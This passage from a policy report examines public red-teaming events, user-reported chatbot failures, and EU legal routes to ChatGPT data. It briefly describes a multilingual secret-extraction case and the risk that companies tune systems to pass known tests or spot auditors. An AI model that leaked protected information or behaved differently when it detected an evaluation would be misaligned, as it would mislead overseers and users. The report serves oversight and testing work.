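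In one situation, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that the AI made women seem scared, while another thought the choice "definitely fits". When different participants saw the same pair, they agreed 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from random choices. But when their 8,010 choices were pooled, 70 situations ranked reliably high or low, compared with about 17 expected by chance.

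Situations about gender identity ranked lowest. One in which every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one ranked 276th out of 306. The researchers can't say why, but some participants found such choices believable, so a crowd can overlook a stereotype because its members share it.

### Public red-teaming events

Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. The practice comes from the armed forces and computer security. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a White House article, describes the first public red-teaming event for language models, held in August 2023 at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, supplied models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

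Contestants in the Generative Red Team Challenge needed to be able to hold a conversation but didn't need to write code. They chose tasks from a board. KQED reports that getting a chatbot to make a false claim about a historical political figure earned 20 points, and getting it to show bias against a group earned 50. The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. They submitted 2,702 apparent faults, or one for every six or seven conversations. Because people were looking for faults and the points influenced where they looked, this ratio isn't a failure rate. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* says that contestants found it hard to make the chatbots break their own rules but easy to make them state falsehoods.

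The event had no technical barriers, but attending cost money. SeedAI, a nonprofit that helped organise it, flew in 220 students from 18 states. The final report's authors included people from Cohere and Google, which had both supplied models, and partners from industry, government and civil society saw the report before publication. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes the authors as saying that their analysis was independent.

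Later events moved online or recruited people for what they knew. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Singapore has held two challenges, and IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) summarises the second.

| Event | Who took part | What they tried to bring out |
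|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 people at the conference | Falsehoods, bias, security faults and others |
| NIST pilot, autumn 2024 | 457 adults living in the United States, online | Harmful food advice, faulty travel plans, film spoilers |
| Singapore, November 2024 | 54 specialists in language and culture from nine countries | Stereotypes in answers to everyday questions |
| Singapore, December 2024 | 308 people from seven countries, online | The same |
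| Singapore, 2026 | Over 80 people from 14 countries | Protected information from test apps |

The 2024 Singapore event is the most useful for judging ordinary use, because IMDA told participants not to attack the models. One sample prompt was a question about how to tell a boss that a new colleague might soon become pregnant and perhaps shouldn't keep her job. Trained graders accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 answers that the specialists flagged as biased, and 86% of the accepted answers had taken only one prompt to produce. Participants earned more points for using fewer prompts, which probably raised that share.

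About 69% of the accepted answers were in regional languages and 31% in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but adds that participants' language skills influenced the result. The 2026 event produced a more direct comparison, though from only one participant. That person needed 58 techniques and over an hour to get a test app to reveal its secret in English, but in Khmer only had to ask whether it knew any special words.

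IMDA and Humane Intelligence analysed the 2024 data, which IMDA plans to turn into benchmarks. These would let other testers reuse what the participants found, but wouldn't require developers to fix the problems.

### Audits and tests that users design

A testing event shows what people can make a system do in an afternoon, but not how it fails them when they are trying to finish an essay. For *MonitrLLM* (2026), Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues built a browser extension that lets people report on their own ChatGPT conversations. The user says what the conversation was for and how it went, rates it from 1 to 5, and pastes in a link to the full text.

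Over two weeks, 26 students submitted 206 reports, and the researchers could analyse 194 of them. The average rating was 4.19, but in 45 conversations (23%) the student's rating or comments showed that ChatGPT had not met the goal. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and noted that about 10% of the answers were inaccurate, but still rated the conversation 4, so a company that looked only at the rating would have counted it as a success.

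Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those with a single question. Longer conversations may not cause failure, since people also send follow-ups when the first answer is bad. The students chose which conversations to report, so the 23% isn't a failure rate for all their use of ChatGPT, or for anyone else's.

Installing the extension takes no technical skill, but someone has to set up a server. The researchers also sorted the failures into types by hand. The code is free, so a school or union could run its own copy, change the questions on the form, and hold the results itself. Ojewale and colleagues add that collecting reports is of little use unless the group has the standing to act on them.

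Communities and professions can also write tests in advance. At the 2024 event at Columbia University, election officials could recognise a wrong answer about voting without knowing how a model works. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes designing audit tools with educators in Hawaii, and notes that community-led tests can find cultural harms that standard ones miss. A teacher might write 50 questions about local history, with notes on what a good answer must include. Writing the questions takes only time, but running the test and analysing the results may still require a specialist. For example, anyone could have typed the 720 prompts in the Rufus dialect audit, but researchers had to design them.

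*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) points out that many projects consult communities only while designing a tool. Some harms from systems that remember their users may appear only after months of use, so a group would need to keep reporting.

### Reporting faults and reading the results

The easiest way to take part is to press the thumbs-down or report button under an answer. The company then decides what to do with the report. One practitioner interviewed for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) said that this is probably a decent way to collect information, but that nobody outside the company knows how it affects the model's training.

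Contest organizers can ask for more evidence. In 2021, Twitter invited users to find biases in the software that cropped its images. At DEF CON in 2024, participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* explains that participants had to find flaws missing from the model card, a document in which developers describe what a model should and shouldn't be able to do. A panel for the vendor judged the reports. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), the panel had to adjust its criteria for what counted as a flaw while participants were submitting reports.

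A single bad answer is seldom enough to change a company's policy. Another practitioner whom Singh and colleagues interviewed said that a company can't base a policy on one example, and that staff first look for similar cases. For dangerous faults, it is worth copying the custom in computer security of telling the company first and giving it time to fix the fault before publishing.

Public dashboards let people examine results without collecting them themselves. AI Watchman's website shows which subjects models refuse. Alexander and colleagues have released their 506 situations and suggest letting the public browse them, compare models and flag troubling cases. A dashboard could help a journalist find a story or a teacher choose a product. But companies don't have to respond to what it shows, and readers can only look up questions that somebody else chose.

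### Free labour or public oversight?

Developers can use public testers as a source of bad answers for improving filters and rules. Testing can also be a form of public oversight, in which people learn how a system fails, argue about what it should do and demand that the company explain itself. Testing at DEF CON in 2023 served both purposes to some extent. But an event designed to collect bad answers may gather thousands of prompts without giving participants any more influence.

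The disagreement about the public's role is older than AI. In the 1920s, the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that modern affairs were too complex for ordinary citizens to follow, and that experts should manage most of them. The philosopher John Dewey answered that experts can't know what people need unless people can tell them. Most users don't know how to retrain a model, but they know more than its engineers about how its answers affect their lives.

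Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They criticise such events for letting the public test only systems that companies have already built. Even paid testers rarely learned what had changed. One had heard that a developer might update its filters or its content policy, but never found out whether it did.

In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (2024), Cohen and Suzor argue that people should be able to challenge decisions about AI from outside, because a company that runs a consultation chooses the participants, the questions and which recommendations to follow. Anthropic, for example, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for Claude. A majority vote can miss a harm that falls on a few people, and a group discussion that ends in consensus can hide who gave way or never took part. To challenge decisions from outside, people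 need ways to organise, a separation of powers in how AI is governed, and information that doesn't come only from the company.

Counting only submitted reports can understate the work people do. In the WeAudit study, users tried an average of five sets of prompts for every report they submitted. Some who wrote few reports found problems that AI practitioners considered especially valuable. One practitioner said it would be unfair to pay only for finished reports, but didn't want to pay people who only pretended to explore.

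Developers value the help. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) conclude from tests at Microsoft that the human element of red teaming is crucial. The ten practitioners who reviewed WeAudit's reports found them informative, and one said, "I learned so much just from skimming". None was testing their own product, so the study doesn't show that such reports lead to fixes.

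Problems are also harder to fix than they look. Developers sometimes respond to biased pictures by adding words such as "female" or "Black" to users' prompts. This is reasonable for pictures of doctors, but it also led Gemini to produce pictures of multiracial German soldiers from the Nazi era. If companies had to publish every finding, some might test less or choose easier tests.

Organisers argue that only outsiders can fill a gap in AI testing. Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom work for Humane Intelligence, say that companies' own testers are often too alike and look for harms that developers have defined, and that small firms may be unable to afford expert testing. Their own experience shows how hard it is to keep participation broad. They chose the testers for a follow-up from the 30 highest scorers in the NIST pilot, a method that tends to favour people who are good at contests,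 though they report that the group was still diverse.

It is fair to call this testing free labour when a company keeps the data and tells the testers nothing. Companies could address much of this criticism by paying testers for their time, including time spent on unsuccessful attempts, and by publishing a list of the faults reported, what they did about each one and why. Testers would still have no say in what gets built.

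### One answer, five scores

Sometimes people disagree because they want different things from an answer, and no amount of testing can settle that. Political even-handedness is a good example. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot, "Should my state require photo ID at the polls?" The chatbot gives three arguments for and three against, at equal length. It adds that proven cases of people impersonating other voters are rare, and declines to pick a side. Five invented graders might score it like this:

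| Grader | What the grader wants | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter of ID laws | Facts that test both sides equally | Fail: the only fact undercuts the case for ID |
| Opponent of ID laws | Space in proportion to the evidence | Fail: equal space flatters the weaker case |
| Newspaper editor | A fair summary of each side | Pass |
| Researcher who tracks refusals | A reply to the question asked | Fail: the voter wanted a recommendation |
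| Election official | Practical help for voters | Fail: the answer omits the state's current rules |

The supporter and the opponent both fail the answer, but for opposite reasons. If they rated its slant from −5 (left) to +5 (right), they might give −3 and +3. The average is zero, the same as for an answer that everyone considered neutral. A company could truthfully publish that average, but both graders would be right to feel ignored.

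A better report would show how the ratings were spread, which groups gave them, and why. It would also state the rule used to calculate any overall score. The company would still have to choose one way for its AI to answer, but readers could see who objects to that choice.

Majority votes can also miss harms that few people recognise. Deng and colleagues had 84 people on Prolific check the students' reports. On average, about 80% of the checkers understood why a report called an image harmful. In a few cases, every member of the research team saw the harm but most checkers didn't. The researchers suspect that the students who wrote these reports belonged to groups with few members among the checkers.

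Suppose 100 people check a report, and ten of them belong to the group it concerns. Nine of those ten see the harm, as do 27 of the other 90. The total is 36%, so a majority vote would reject the report. Counting the two groups separately gives 90% and 30%, which would show that the report deserves another look. But with only ten people, the true share in the affected group could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Testers should therefore recruit more people from the most affected groups than their share of the population would require.

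Discussion can explain why people disagree, which numbers alone don't show. On WeAudit's forum, one student disputed a report about pictures of angry men and women, pointing out that their expressions were very similar. Practitioners found such exchanges more useful than votes alone. The forum also suited people who didn't enjoy testing. Seven of the nine most active commenters had written only one or two reports.

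### What broad access would require

Judging answers can be cheap. Alexander and colleagues paid each participant $3, or about $19 an hour, for a total of $1,500 for 8,010 choices, not counting fees and the researchers' own time. The tools cost far more. Transluce, the nonprofit behind Docent, set out to raise $11 million in one year, and only about a fifth of its funding was earned revenue. The tools can stay free for community groups only if someone else pays for them.

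Running a project in several languages takes more than translating the website. The Singapore event needed graders who could recognise a stereotype in Thai or Korean. IMDA found human testing and grading so demanding that it is looking for ways to automate them.

Twelve of the 206 MonitrLLM reports were unusable because the links to the conversations had stopped working. A tool should save the full conversation and its date when the user submits it. This can conflict with privacy. MonitrLLM rightly lets users delete their reports, but others can't check a report once it is deleted. A group could keep the total and note how many reports people had withdrawn.

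WeAudit's users took over 12 minutes on average to submit their first report. Examples with a short explanation of the harm helped them get started, and people who viewed more examples reported more faults per prompt. Some users copied the examples closely, so organisers should vary them. Checkers most often rejected reports because they couldn't follow them, so reports also need plain language.

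**Protection for participants.** People who look for harmful answers will see some, so they need a warning and the freedom to stop. They may also not want to tell a company about their disability or religion. WeAudit lets users tick a box to say that a report concerns their own identity, without specifying it. MonitrLLM identifies users by a random code instead of an account. Neither measure stops a company from suspending users' accounts for testing its chatbot, and protection against that is partly a question of law.

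## What can outsiders legally see, do and demand?

Anyone may ask ChatGPT a question and publish the answer. Legal problems arise when testers use software to ask thousands of questions, or when they want to see what other people have asked. Companies' terms of service govern most testing. Access to companies' records depends on the law. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers the broadest right of access, and its strictest duties will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027.

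### Testing against the terms of service

OpenAI's 2025 terms forbade users from extracting ChatGPT's output automatically, and Anthropic's forbade using bots and scripts on Claude's consumer app without its permission. Google banned automated access that ignored the machine-readable instructions on its web pages. All three sell API access, so an auditor can use code to send 10,000 ordinary prompts without breaking these rules. But Wang, Baumann and colleagues found that chatbots' websites scored lower than the same companies' APIs, so an API audit tests a somewhat different product from the one most people use.

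A tester who breaks the terms of service is more likely to lose an account than to face a lawsuit. Midjourney, an image-generation company, banned the film artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether its system would reproduce images from films. Losing an account can end a monitoring project, especially if the company also stops the tester from opening new ones.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith or suspend their accounts. But somebody trying to get instructions for a weapon could claim to be doing research. They suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, and that suspended testers should be able to appeal. Vetting would work well for academics, but a local newspaper or a parents' group would still need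 somebody to vouch for it.

US copyright law has offered little help. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for researchers who get around technical restrictions to test AI systems for bias and other harms. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change.

Companies also run programmes for researchers. OpenAI has offered up to $1,000 in API credits, and Anthropic has given free credits for work on AI safety. The credits help with costs but don't allow automated testing of the apps. According to Democracy Reporting International's *Access Granted*, Google's researcher programme lets approved applicants use software to collect data from its search interface, while most large platforms offer only an API. A company can refuse an applicant or close such a programme, unless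 the law requires it to give access.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The DSA sets extra duties for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first chatbot in that group. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). Six months earlier the figure was 120.4 million (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026, *Between search and platform*). The Commission publishes such figures without endorsing how companies calculate them.

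January 2027 is the date to use for the start of the new duties, because it comes from the official announcement. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* allows four months from the date it notified the company, "i.e. by January 2027". *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, also gives January 2027, while PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December.

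| DSA article | What OpenAI must do | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 34 and 35 | Assess "systemic risks", meaning broad harms to society, and reduce them | Which faults OpenAI looked for and what it did about them |
| 37 | Have an independent audit every year | Whether the auditor thinks OpenAI has met its duties |
| 39 | Keep a public archive of advertisements | Who advertised in ChatGPT, to whom, and how many people saw it |
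| 40(4) | Give internal data to researchers whom a regulator has vetted | Possibly the question mix and failure rates |
| 40(12) | Give a wider group of researchers data that is "publicly accessible" | Unclear, because most answers are private |

The risks include illegal content and harm to minors, users' well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. OpenAI must also assess any new feature that could critically affect these risks before launching it. For example, OpenAI could examine how often ChatGPT gives wrong voting deadlines in Greek, and then fix the problem or send users to an official website. But OpenAI would choose the tests and write the report, which could be vague about failure rates.

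Companies publish their risk and audit reports together, up to three months after receiving the audit, and may remove confidential parts. If OpenAI's first audit takes the full year, its reports may not appear until spring 2028, long after the company has replaced the models they describe. Regulators don't have to wait for publication, because Article 40 lets them demand data and have a company explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. The text of the article is in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

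The advertising archive may also contain information about conversation topics. PPC Land reports that OpenAI began showing advertisements to some European users in August 2026, with the advertisements chosen by conversation topic, general location and type of device. The archive must state the main targeting criteria and how many people each advertisement reached. If OpenAI lists topics among those criteria, outsiders might get an idea of which subjects are common, but only a very rough one, because an advertisement's reach also depends on how much the advertiser pays.

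### Applying for internal data

Article 40(4) is the provision most likely to let outsiders find out what users ask and how often. Suppose a political scientist in Lyon wants to know what ChatGPT tells French voters. She could ask OpenAI for weekly counts of conversations about voting, and for permission to read a random sample of them on a secure computer system. With that data, she could estimate how often people ask about voting and how often the answers are wrong.

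She would apply through an EU website to the French regulator or directly to Coimisiún na Meán, its Irish counterpart. The Irish regulator makes the final decision because OpenAI's main EU office is in Ireland. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, say who funds the work and show that she can protect the data. She must also explain why she needs these data and promise to publish her results free of charge. Researchers outside the EU can also apply, but only to study risks in the EU.

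The regulator then has 80 working days, or 16 weeks, to send OpenAI a formal request or explain why it won't, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). The regulator can extend that deadline. If the researcher applied on the first working day of January 2027, OpenAI might not receive the request until after the first round of France's presidential election that April.

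OpenAI would have 15 days to ask for changes to the request. It could do so only if it didn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It would also have to propose another way to meet the researcher's needs. The regulator would then have 15 days to decide. Commercial interests do not automatically justify refusal, but they may justify stricter conditions, such as requiring the researcher to work on the company's own secure system.

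Researchers also have to request data they have never seen. Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, call this an information asymmetry, since companies expect precise requests but only they know what they store. *Puppets or partners?* (2026), an article about coordinated online propaganda, makes the same complaint. Companies are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, which should help, and researchers may request data the catalogues leave out. OpenAI's catalogue would be most useful if it listed the labels the company already gives conversations, such as topic, language and whether ChatGPT searched the web.

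Early experience is discouraging. Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and applicants had withdrawn six of them, according to PPC Land. *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, by the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, describes one of the first applications. In late October 2025, within days of the new rules taking effect, AlgorithmWatch asked for data showing how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many just read the AI Overview. In February 2024, it had filed a request about chatbots and the European elections, but the EU took another 20 months to put the procedure into operation.

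In its AI Overviews request, AlgorithmWatch asks for the kind of figure that outside testing can't produce. It sent the request to the German regulator, which can help negotiate a solution if Google objects. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reported in September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access for this investigation. No findings seem to have appeared, and it is unclear what data, if any, Google has provided.

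### Do the rules cover chat or only search?

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts partly by searching the web. Mast (2026) points out in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* that the Commission had not published its decision by 2 September, so lawyers had to interpret a short press release. MLex reports that a group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and chat count as one service or two.

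The answer could determine which election questions the rules cover. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election. That request should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for might not, even though it gives ChatGPT more room to influence the user. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries, so a narrow reading could exclude more than half of them.

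Article 34 of the DSA requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and "related systems", which Vermeulen and Lemoine argue could include chat. Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT may be a search engine even when it isn't searching. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. A model trained on much of the web can answer many of the same questions from what it has learned, so users may not care whether it looked anything up.

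That second argument stretches the definition, because a model answering from memory doesn't search websites. Other designations also support a narrow reading. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and WhatsApp for its public channels, and excluded private messages from both. But unlike private messages, which come from other people, ChatGPT's answers come from OpenAI's own system, whether or not it searches the web.

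The "related systems" argument is more convincing. The same conversation can move from a search for candidates to advice about them in one message, and an assessment that covered only the search would miss an obvious risk. The Commission can also investigate related systems. It is less certain that researchers could demand logs of conversations in which ChatGPT never used search. Until that is settled, the researcher in Lyon would do well to make a separate request for conversations that used search, so that a dispute over the other conversations doesn't delay the whole request.

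Some lawyers doubt that chatbots fit the DSA at all. Joan Barata, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*, says that a chatbot's content policy is partly written rules and partly technical. A regulator can check a social network by comparing a deleted post with the rule against it, but to check ChatGPT it may have to examine how training changed the model.

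### What is "publicly accessible" in a private chat?

Article 40(12) lets researchers obtain publicly accessible data without belonging to a university or waiting for a regulator to vet them. They must still be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and study systemic risks in the EU. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* gives a library of public posts as an example of such data, but ChatGPT has no public feed.

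Some ChatGPT content is clearly public, such as conversations users have published as web pages. Other people's ordinary conversations almost certainly aren't. It's less clear whether the answers ChatGPT would give to a researcher's own questions are public. If they count as publicly accessible, researchers could claim a right to collect them with software, and OpenAI would struggle to use its terms of service to stop them.

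Daphne Keller, a specialist in internet law, argues in *The Stakes of "Publicly Accessible"* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that "publicly accessible" should cover whatever a platform displays to the public, though she doesn't discuss chatbots. She thinks a login that anyone can get automatically shouldn't necessarily make information private. Other parts of Article 40 protect privacy by requiring researchers to collect only what their project needs.

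Search engines are the best comparison. Like a chatbot, Google produces a page only when somebody enters a query, and it lets approved researchers collect its results pages with software. ChatGPT's answer to "When is the election?" seems comparable if the researcher uses a new account with no memory. OpenAI could object that a search page mainly lists material that is already public, whereas ChatGPT writes new text for one person. That objection is weak when the researcher is the person asking, because nobody else's privacy is at stake. It would be much stronger if she wanted answers shaped by another user's memory or past chats.

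The Commission has already decided that a company cannot avoid Article 40(12) through its own terms. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers proper access to public data, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. X's terms had prohibited scraping, the automated copying of web pages. The Commission also found that charging for access, especially without a free alternative, unlawfully restricts research.

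A legal right to data doesn't guarantee that researchers will get usable data. Seiling and colleagues found that application forms for public data ranged from 8 questions at Snap to 55 at Meta. Some companies unlawfully turned researchers away for living outside the EU, and others repeatedly asked them to narrow their projects. Researchers who got access sometimes found errors in the data, which they could detect only by scraping the same pages themselves. They would likewise need to check answers from any official channel for collecting ChatGPT's output against what ordinary users see in the app.

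### A false answer in court

People can also challenge a particular AI answer in court. Stan warns that if the Commission had called ChatGPT a platform instead of a search engine, this might have helped OpenAI avoid liability. Platform laws often protect companies from responsibility for what their users post, but a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own system, so that protection doesn't suit it well.

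A Munich court took a similar view of Google's AI Overviews on 28 May 2026. It held Google directly liable for false statements about two publishers and granted an interim injunction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* (2026). Ad Hoc News' *German Court Holds Google Fully Liable for AI-Generated Search Summaries* (2026) reports that the judges treated the summaries as Google's own content rather than as links to other people's content. The court ordered Google to stop distributing the statements and pay 80% of the legal costs. The ruling was not yet final in mid-June.

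The case also shows how hard it can be to get an answer corrected. An English text of the judgment, published by PPC Land (2026), describes searches that combined a redacted name with the word "scam". The publishers complained by letter and email. Google replied that it couldn't process a complaint sent that way and directed them to an online form, then asked for more information. Meanwhile, the same search began producing different summaries, including one that warned readers not to confuse the firm with a "dubious" firm.

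Anyone planning a similar case should save the answer at once, with the exact query and date. A court can rule on one false statement without knowing how many people saw it, so the publishers could win without learning how far the damage had spread. A wrong answer about a polling place defames nobody, so it might never lead to a case like this.

### What companies disclose

Social media companies publish regular transparency reports on the posts they remove. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2023 that generative AI companies should do something similar for harmful outputs. The companies have since released some relevant figures, such as OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis and Anthropic's figure for the share of conversations that are about elections. These figures are hard to compare or follow over time because they have mostly appeared in separate announcements that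 use different definitions.

A useful report would give both how often users ask a certain kind of question and how often the system answers it wrongly. Suppose a company reported 40,000 conversations about registration deadlines in one month, and reviewers found wrong answers in 12 of a random 400. That 3% error rate implies about 1,200 conversations with a wrong answer, though sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 600 to 2,100. Outsiders could then ask the same questions themselves and compare their error rate with the company's.

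System prompts are easier to publish. Anthropic publishes the ones for Claude's apps, and xAI has published Grok's since May 2025. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave, but not ChatGPT's complete system prompt. Published prompts let outsiders see when a company changes an instruction, such as one about elections. Outsiders still can't see filters or training, and xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 on separate code.

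The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. New criteria and newly included companies could explain part of the decline, so it doesn't show that every company became more secretive. The index also scores whether a company discloses information, not whether that information is true. Use and impact after release were among the areas companies disclosed least about, and outsiders need that information to estimate how many people a fault reaches.

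The EU's AI Act gives outsiders little additional information about chatbots' everyday answers. Companies must tell people when they are talking to an AI system and mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. These marks can help researchers trace an image or text after it leaves the chatbot. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, but don't have to publish those reports. Mast suggests that the two laws could complement each other, with the AI Act covering risks from models and the DSA covering how people use the services built on them.

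A narrower California law, signed in October 2025, should produce public figures. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and a state office will publish the data. But a company with 10,000 referrals could be handling nearly every crisis well or missing most of them, and readers couldn't tell which without the number of conversations that called for a referral. A separate California law requires the largest AI developers to publish information about catastrophic risks, but readers can learn little from it about ordinary answers.

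### Are the objections convincing?

Privacy is the most serious objection to mandatory access, since removing names doesn't make chat histories anonymous. Google has raised the same concern about a different EU law, the Digital Markets Act, which makes it share search data with rivals after anonymising personal information. *Google says privacy at risk in EU 'overreach'* (Crofts, 2026) quotes the company's complaint of "dangerously ineffective privacy protections". The Commission went ahead, and Google failed to get 90% of unique queries removed from the data, according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*.

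Google has a point about privacy, because unusual queries often identify the person asking. But researchers could learn what people ask about, and how often, from counts that companies' own tools already produce, without seeing individual queries. They could also check a sample of answers in a secure research room. Privacy is therefore a strong reason to withhold full histories but a weak one to withhold counts, such as how many people ask about voting.

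**Trade secrets** are a better reason for limiting who sees some information than for keeping it from everyone. A detailed description of ChatGPT's filters could help people get around them, and a competitor could learn from its training methods. Neither concern applies to publishing how often ChatGPT answers election questions incorrectly. The DSA sensibly requires a company that objects to a data request to propose an alternative. But researchers may not know enough about the company's data to judge the alternative, so the regulator needs its own technical experts.

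Access also costs money. OpenAI would have to prepare data, run secure systems and answer requests. That is a modest burden for a company with 159 million monthly search users in the EU, and smaller companies are exempt from these duties. Researchers and regulators may find it harder to pay. Seiling and colleagues warn that researchers need substantial funding to handle the data securely, and that the Irish regulator could become a bottleneck because so many large companies have their EU base in Ireland. If governments underfund that regulator, researchers could wait months even when a company meets every deadline.

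Companies may also tune their systems to pass known tests. Keeping some questions secret reduces the problem, but a company might recognise an auditor's account or pattern of use. A random sample of last month's real conversations is much harder to prepare for, because the system has already given the answers. The regulator would have to specify how to draw the sample, so that the company couldn't choose which conversations to include.
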